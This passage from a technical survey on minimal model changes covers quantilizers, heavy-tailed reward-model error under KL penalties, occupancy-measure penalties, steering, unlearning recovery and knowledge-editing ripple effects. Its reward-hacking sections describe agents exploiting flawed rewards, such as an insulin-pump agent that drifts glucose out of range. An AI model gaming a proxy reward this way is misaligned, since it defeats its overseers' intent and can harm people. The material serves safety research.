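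Hidden benefits also weaken the quantilizer's guarantee. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits an action's true value into a part that the designer has written down and a hidden part. Suppose the hidden part averages −1 under the trusted policy. If it is never positive, its average under a 0.1-quantilizer can't fall below −10. If it can reach +1, the bound drops to −19, because 90% of the trusted policy's actions could have a hidden value of +1 while the 10% that the quantilizer picks from average −19. If the hidden part has no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and plain imitation is the safest choice.

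Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a flawed reward. On all three, they beat agents that simply maximised the reward. Compared with imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car uphill and at video pinball. Pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied, so the theory didn't predict where the method would help. One possible reason is that a quantilizer trained on a limited set of demonstrations only approximates the ideal one.

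### Reward errors with heavy tails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well under a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings. Training usually includes a KL penalty to keep the model near the original, partly because the reward model is less reliable on unusual text.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when this protection fails. It writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. The error is heavy-tailed if its probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. If it is, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. If V is also light-tailed, such a policy is no more useful than the original model.

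The proof raises the total probability of responses with errors above some threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. With c = 10, we can compare an error that initially exceeds t with probability t⁻³ to one that exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | Heavy tail: rise in average error | Heavy tail: KL | Light tail: rise in average error | Light tail: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 nats | 10 | 9.9 nats |
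| 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.0003 nats | 10 | 10 nats |

When the reward error has a heavy tail, the policy can exploit larger errors less often, which keeps the reward high while the divergence shrinks towards zero. This doesn't work with a light tail, because extreme errors are then so improbable that relying on them never reduces the divergence needed for the same reward.

A ratio cap prevents this whenever the average size of the error is finite. If we take the size of the error as the cost c(a), the quantilizer bound limits its average to at most 1/q times its original value. Chi-squared divergence also works for the heavy tail in the table, where it grows from about 100,000 to 100 million between the two rows. But if the tail falls only as t⁻¹·⁵, the error has infinite variance and chi-squared divergence shrinks to zero as well.

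In practice, the rewards from reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the rewards looked approximately normal on most of the text they sampled. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the highest-reward sequence in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so heavy tails could still exist.

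Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee safety, either. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimisation under a KL penalty eventually raises the true value without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of that value, but real errors probably aren't independent. If the reward model makes its largest errors on mediocre responses, for instance, pushing for a very high score selects mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked so far.

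### Distance between the states an agent visits

Small changes in an agent's actions can also add up over many steps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated insulin pump whose reward includes the cost of insulin. The trained agent gives slightly less insulin at each step, so its actions stay close to those of the trusted policy, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

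They propose comparing occupancy measures instead. An occupancy measure records how often the agent is in each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. If the flawed reward and the true reward have a correlation of r under the trusted policy, then

> true gain ≥ (1/r) × (reward gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Each gain is relative to the trusted policy, in units of that reward's standard deviation. With r = 0.8, a reward gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. At χ² = 4 the bound is −0.25, so the agent may have done harm. The distance is still an average, but the bound holds for every true reward with that correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give such a bound.

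The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) for each penalty in five environments, with its strength chosen to give the best result.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
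| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

In the glucose task, switching from actions to occupancy gained about 25,000 points, while switching from KL to chi-squared gained only another 1,300. In the gridworld, switching to occupancy alone gained 0.53 and switching to chi-squared alone lost 0.09, but making both switches gained 2.84. The chatbot answers single messages, so actions and occupancy are equivalent there, and chi-squared's lead of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between KL runs. A real designer also couldn't choose the best penalty strength this way, because doing so requires the true reward. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

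*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the correlation framework, using robust optimisation to find the policy with the best worst case. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that the baseline is usually a model that predicts what a trusted policy would do, not the trusted policy itself. They prove that a KL limit based on such a model is unreliable for a sufficiently capable agent. Today's systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but an experiment with a language model gave some evidence that the concern is realistic. A ratio cap has a related weakness. If the predictive model gives a probability of one in a thousand to something the trusted policy would never do, a cap of 10 lets the agent do it up to 1% of the time.

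### Rare features

Weighting by covariance creates the same problem inside a model. In COAST, the steering method of Nguyen and colleagues, a feature's weight is roughly the average square of its strength over ordinary text. A feature with strength 1 on every second token has a weight of 0.5. One with strength 1 on one token in 10,000 has a weight of 0.0001, so the same change to it counts 5,000 times less, even if the model uses it to detect requests for help with a weapon.

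Choosing the minimal intervention favors disturbing such a feature. Suppose a change can reach its goal equally well through either of these two features, so q = (1, 1) and M = diag(0.5, 0.0001). The single-goal formula gives d = (0.0002, 0.9998), which puts almost all of the change on the rare feature.

The consequences depend on the kind of intervention. A knowledge edit of this form would alter the layer's output mainly on the rare tokens, which few tests would cover. AlphaEdit would probably allow changes along this direction, since 0.0001 is far below its threshold of 0.01. A steering vector acts on every token, so it could make the model behave as though the rare feature were present in ordinary text.

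One reply is to weight features by importance. Nguyen and colleagues allow for this with the matrix

> Σ_w = E[w(f) ff'],

where w(f) says how much the designer cares about the feature f. Setting w to 5,000 for the rare feature would cancel its disadvantage. A cruder method is to add relevant text to the sample. If the feature is active on every token of the added text, making that text 1% of the sample raises the feature's weight about a hundredfold.

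Both methods require somebody to know which features matter, and the ordinary sample won't reveal all of them. In COAST's sample of 100,000 tokens, a feature active on one token in a million has about a 90% chance of never appearing.

A designer who doesn't know which features matter can justify using Euclidean length by considering the worst case. The change along a feature f of length 1 is f'd, and its largest possible size over all such features is the length of d. In the example, the shortest change is (0.5, 0.5), which disturbs the rare feature half as much but the common feature much more.

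### A steering direction for the worst case

Steering by the difference in means also has a worst-case justification, though of a different kind. Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI considered a designer who has labelled examples of a concept, such as truth, but doesn't know exactly what the model uses. The labels may contain mistakes, or the model may rely on a related concept.

Let δ be the difference between the two class means, and suppose that the model reads its own concept with a linear predictor β'x + α. The only assumption is that this predictor does better on the designer's labels than a constant guess. The proof then has three steps:

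1. Any such predictor has β'δ > 0. Otherwise its average output would be no higher for the positive class than for the negative one, and by Jensen's inequality a constant would do at least as well.
2. Any β with β'δ > 0 can belong to such a predictor, after suitable rescaling and a suitable choice of α. The designer therefore can't rule out any of them.
3. Adding a vector u changes the prediction by β'u. If u has a component perpendicular to δ, some allowed β makes this change negative. Only a vector along δ is safe for all of them.

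For example, let δ = (1, 0) and u = (0.8, 0.6). The predictor β = (1, −2) is allowed because β'δ = 1, which means steering along δ pushes the model the right way by 1. But steering along u would push it the wrong way, since β'u = 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4.

The worst case here is over the predictors the model might use, so the result guarantees the direction of the intended effect but doesn't limit the side effects of steering. It also doesn't guarantee a useful amount of the effect, because an allowed β can be almost perpendicular to δ. A second post from EleutherAI reports a similar result for concept erasure.

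### The case for averages

A ratio cap can rule out the change a designer wants. If a model gives the corrected answer a probability of 0.1%, a cap of 10 allows at most 1%, so no successful knowledge edit could meet it. The cap would have to apply to everything except the intended change. Agents face a similar restriction. According to *When to use quantilization*, the method suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator is enough, and it is still uncertain whether any really important task qualifies.

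Averages are also much easier to measure. To estimate KL divergence, developers usually sample responses from the model in training and average the difference between the two models' log-probabilities (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). But that sample may miss the response with the largest probability ratio. If training raises a response's probability from one in a billion to one in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 responses has about a 90% chance of missing it, even though the ratio is 10,000. Sampling therefore can't confirm a cap on the ratio afterwards, so a designer who wants one has to build it into the method, as in a quantilizer.

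There is a principled argument for the KL penalty too. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy is

> P(a) = P₀(a) e^(r(a)/β) / Z,

where r(a) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. On this view, the penalty describes how far the evidence should move the model.

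The formula also implies that a KL penalty gives worst-case protection when rewards are bounded. If they lie between 0 and 1, then Z is at least 1 and no action's probability can grow by a factor of more than e^(1/β). For β = 1, this is the ratio cap of e from the start of the section. For β = 0.1, it is about 22,000, which would let the one-in-a-million disaster reach a probability of 2.2%. A designer can often bound the reward by clipping it, but Kwa and colleagues warn against doing this when extreme outcomes can really occur. An agent that trades shares under a clipped reward, for example, has no reason to avoid a huge loss more than a moderate one.

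## Is the smallest change the safest one?

Small changes have more predictable effects than large ones, because the approximations behind most of these methods hold only near the baseline. In Picozzi's tests, for example, predictions of the benefit of Fisher steering became less accurate as the steps grew. Small changes also tend to preserve more of a model's abilities, including ones nobody thought to test, and are usually easier to undo.

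But being easy to undo is a drawback when a developer removes dangerous knowledge from a model and then publishes the weights, because the removal has to last. A small change can also be too narrow. If a model learns that a footballer has moved to a club abroad, its answers about his league and country of residence should change too.

### Forgetting that does not last

A recovery test trains an unlearned model a little more and checks whether the forgotten material comes back. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers small enough that they could also train the retrained model as a baseline. The forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, because a model classifies typical ones correctly even if it never trained on them.

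The retrained model classified about half of the unusual pictures correctly, and further training on the retained pictures didn't change that. Several unlearning methods also brought accuracy down to about 50%, but after the same further training, accuracy rose to nearly 100%, even though that training included none of the unusual pictures. The unlearned models must have kept information that the retrained model never had.

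The methods that resisted recovery better had generally moved the weights further from the original model in Euclidean distance. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods to increase this distance. One adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retained pictures, while another directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted recovery much better than earlier methods.

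A third method makes the model perform badly at the midpoint between the old and new weights. It moved the weights less and helped less. Such a drop in performance between two sets of weights, called a barrier, is an incomplete guide to how much the models differ. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) found that models with no barrier between them can still differ substantially on measures of privacy.

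The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures, which supports the argument that small changes preserve abilities.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned one. In tests with Korean and arithmetic, the new model relearned the forgotten skill much more slowly than the unlearned model did, although the two had behaved alike. A developer can therefore keep the change in predictions small while replacing all the weights.

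### Which weights move

The distance the weights move can't fully explain how quickly forgotten knowledge returns. Swapping two hidden units moves the weights without changing any output, and ordinary further training then proceeds exactly as it would have without the swap, so the knowledge returns just as quickly.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue that robust unlearning changes the weights that matter for the forgotten text and leaves alone those that matter for the retained text. They reason that training adjusts a weight in proportion to its input, so if retained text never activates that input, further training on that text can't reverse a change to the weight.

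A model with two weights shows the difference. Suppose it computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and starts with weights (1, 2). It outputs 1 on the retained input (1, 0) and 3 on the forgotten input (1, 1). The goal is to lower its output on the forgotten input to 1. Further training on the retained input then changes only the first weight and returns the output on that input to 1.

| Change to the weights | Squared length | Forgotten output after the change | After further training |
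|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest, (−1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Second weight only, (0, −2) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| First weight only, (−2, 0) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The shortest change is half undone. The other two are equally long, but one lasts and the other reverses completely. A method that kept the retained output at exactly 1 would have to make the lasting change. Methods for large networks only approximately preserve the outputs on retained data, so they can end up with a mixture of the lasting and reversible changes.

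To measure where an update falls, Chen and colleagues score every weight twice. If a weight has size |W|, and its input has typical size f on forgotten text and r on retained text, its forget importance is F = |W|f/r and its retain importance is R = |W|r/f. With D as the list of squared weight changes, the forget-retain alignment gap is

> cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

They tested this measure on Llama models that had unlearned some of TOFU's made-up authors. The recovery tests used retained data, forgotten data or both. The table gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter model. Recovery is the average rise in a score from 0 to 1 that is high when the model can complete a forgotten answer from a short opening. Utility, also from 0 to 1, measures performance on everything else just after unlearning. The retrained model's utility was 0.66. FRP, their own method, sets selected weights to zero.

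| Method | Distance moved | Alignment gap (×100) | Utility | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.4 | 0.002 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| NPO | 1.5 | 0.002 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 1.5 | 0.007 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Selective pruning | 192 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| FRP | 182 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| FRP with a penalty on retain importance | 162 | 3.7 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

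Selective pruning moved the weights furthest, but its model recovered about twice as much as the NPO model, whose weights had moved less than a hundredth as far. Across 30 models of both sizes, recovery had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the alignment gap and −0.36 with distance. Without the FRP models, these correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

The averages in the table are less encouraging than those correlations. Among the four methods that change nearly all the weights, RMU had the largest alignment gap and its model recovered the most. The same was true for the model with 1 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure separates selective updates from diffuse ones much better than it ranks the diffuse ones. FRP also reduced utility substantially.

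The distance a model's weights move can be a misleading sign of robustness. As a control, Chen and colleagues added random noise to a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters until its weights had moved about as far as FRP moved them. The model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions hardly changed, from 58.3% to 56.2%, and it didn't rise in the recovery test. A predictor based on distance would have rated the model as robust, but its accuracy didn't rise because there was almost nothing to recover.

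General damage can also look like resistance to recovery. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports recovery tests on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The version made with RMU, which had changed mainly on the hazardous topics, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Versions that had changed a lot on ordinary text regained little because their general behaviour had already collapsed.

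Even removing all information about the forgotten data might not prevent a model from recovering it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs cases in which a model contains no such information and still learns the data in a single training step. A guarantee against recovery therefore has to account for how the model learns as well as what it contains.

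### Hiding a feature instead of deleting it

Hiding a feature is sometimes a smaller change than erasing it, if distance is measured on the other outputs. In Samanta and colleagues' small networks, features A and B pointed in opposite directions, and erasing B with LEACE more than doubled the error on A. When they instead hid B by training its output to stay near zero with the encoder fixed, the error on A remained at 0.020.

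The hidden feature was partly recoverable. After suppression, B's output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it no better than chance. Restoring one number, the output's old bias, made the output rank an input with B above one without it 82% of the time. This required a copy of the old bias, so it isn't a general method of attack. It also worked much less well in a deeper network.

The lower bound given earlier, on how far an eraser must stretch some vector to delete B and keep A exactly, has a short proof. Let u and v be the directions of A and B, each with length 1, and let ρ be the cosine between them. The eraser P must satisfy Pu = u and Pv = 0. Now consider the vector u − ρv:

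- Its length before erasure is √(1 − ρ²).
- P turns it into u, which has length 1.
- P has therefore stretched it by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²).

The factor is 22 for ρ = 0.999 and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. A designer who caps the stretching has to accept some failure. For example, with ρ = 0.99 and a cap of 2, an eraser that removes B completely must change A's direction vector by at least 72% of its length.

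Samanta and colleagues also let the encoder train, which can weaken B at its source. When they trained only the other 15 outputs and left B in the inputs, the length of B's contribution fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they set B to zero in the inputs, its contribution stayed at 0.2. B's signal disturbs the other predictions without helping them, so training on those predictions reduces it. After the drop to 0.0025, a flexible predictor could still detect B with a score of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. They don't claim that language models behave the same way.

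### Facts that ought to change

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "ripple effects" for the further changes that an edit implies. If Lionel Messi moves to Inter Miami, his league changes as well. If Prince gains a sibling, the siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson" and "the founder of Paisley Park Records" must change too, because both refer to Prince. His mother and existing siblings should stay the same.

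Their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests both kinds of fact. It includes only edits that succeeded and questions that the model could answer beforehand. Average accuracy for ROME, MEMIT and a third editor was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the type of edit. Accuracy was especially low for edits to well-known subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

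Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures for each method and model. In at least 68% of them, the model had dropped its old answer but not given the right new one, so too little change wasn't the main problem. The best method changed no weights. It put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to how far its consequences spread.

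An editing method can preserve existing answers and still fail to update facts that follow from the edit. In *SUIT*'s (2025) evaluation of 100 edits, AlphaEdit scored 100% on keeping other correct answers to the edited question, such as a person's existing siblings, but 21% on logical consequences. It scored zero on questions that reach the edited fact through another subject, like the one about the founder of Paisley Park.

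*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of failure in tests of five editors on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, while 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same were lost. GLAME, an editor that uses a graph of related facts, was the best of the five on both measures, so there wasn't always a trade-off between them.

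The difficulty comes partly from the same geometry as erasure. Suppose an edit must add r to the output for one key and leave the output for another unchanged, where both keys have length 1 and the cosine between them is c. By the argument used for P, the edit must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − c²) times the length of r. If the second output could change, a factor equal to the length of r would be enough. Keeping the second output exactly the same can therefore require a much larger edit when the two keys are close.

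Huang and colleagues' method, JNO, computes the new values for an edit and its consequences together. It penalises large shifts for keys close to protected ones, and very different targets for keys close to each other. In Llama-3-8B, JNO's accuracy on logical consequences was 72.1%, compared with 60.5% for AlphaEdit, and its accuracy on unrelated facts about the same subject was 72.4%, compared with 55.7%. Slightly fewer edits succeeded with JNO, 96.2% compared with 99.2%.

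JNO still looks for a small change, but it has a broader goal. A person or program has to decide which facts belong in that goal. Huang and colleagues generated these lists of facts partly with logical rules, and a check of 600 edits found that about 90% of the lists were valid.

The same question arises in unlearning, where Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A version of it also applies to low-impact agents, because a penalty that encourages offsetting can lead an agent to undo the good effects of its task.

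### The smallest revision of a set of beliefs

Philosophers have studied a similar problem, called belief revision, for decades. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) applies their work to language models. In the classical AGM theory, an agent that learns something that conflicts with its beliefs should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value. This requires ranking beliefs, and philosophers haven't agreed on how to do that.

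In one published example, a model is told that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. It could conclude that both are American or that both are Canadian. Each conclusion changes one man's nationality, so counting changes doesn't decide between them. A designer would have to choose which belief carries the larger penalty for changing, much as a weighting matrix penalizes changes in some directions more than in others.

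Hase and colleagues prefer Bayesian updating, which handles degrees of belief. Bayesian updating is itself a minimal change if the distance is the new-to-old KL divergence over complete descriptions of the world. Let P be the old distribution and E the new fact. For any new distribution Q that makes E certain,

> KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(E)) + KL(Q‖P given E).

The first term is the same for every Q, and the second is zero only if Q is the Bayesian update.

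This can give the opposite ranking from a distance that treats each answer separately. Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability to someone having attended a school of architecture. It assigns an 80% probability to the person being an architect if they attended and 5% if they didn't, or 12.5% overall. An edit then raises the probability of attendance to 100%.

| Update | Probability of being an architect | KL over both facts together | KL for each fact, added up |
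|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 80% | 2.30 nats | 3.49 nats |
| Leave occupation alone | 12.5% | 3.36 nats | 2.30 nats |

Keeping the occupation the same is the smaller change if a designer measures each answer separately, but the larger change if the designer measures both facts together, because it breaks the link between school and occupation. A KL penalty computed on each prompt separately therefore discourages correct ripple effects, unless the designer excludes the prompts whose answers should change from the penalty.

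To test this kind of link, Hase and colleagues trained a language model on artificial sentences in which, for instance, a person's education made some occupations more likely. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After they edited the language model, its probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian ones.

For real models, it is often unknown what else should change after an edit. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. Nobody can say what else would be true if the moon were made of cheese. It is also unclear whether a language model has one set of beliefs or imitates many authors with different ones. This uncertainty is one reason to prefer small changes, since a designer who can't list an edit's consequences has little basis for making further changes.

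### When to prefer a larger change

For unlearning, the best evidence would come from comparing models that have forgotten equally well and kept the same abilities, but differ in how far their weights moved and which weights moved. Researchers would give all the models the same recovery test and include two controls, one with random noise of the same length and one with hidden units swapped. If models that moved further recovered less of the forgotten knowledge, even when the changes fell on the same weights, that would be a reason to prefer larger changes. If only the choice of weights mattered, moving them further would just put other abilities at risk.

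The tests should also match what an attacker can do. A company that hosts a model and lets nobody else train it may not need to defend against further training, so a small change that hides the knowledge could be enough. If the company publishes the weights, it has more reason to make a larger change that removes the knowledge permanently, even if the model loses some ability. That reason disappears if further training restores the knowledge just as fast as it would after the small change.

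Before running a knowledge editor, researchers should list which facts must change and which must stay the same. They should score the two groups separately. A larger edit is better if it corrects more of the first group without losing more of the second.
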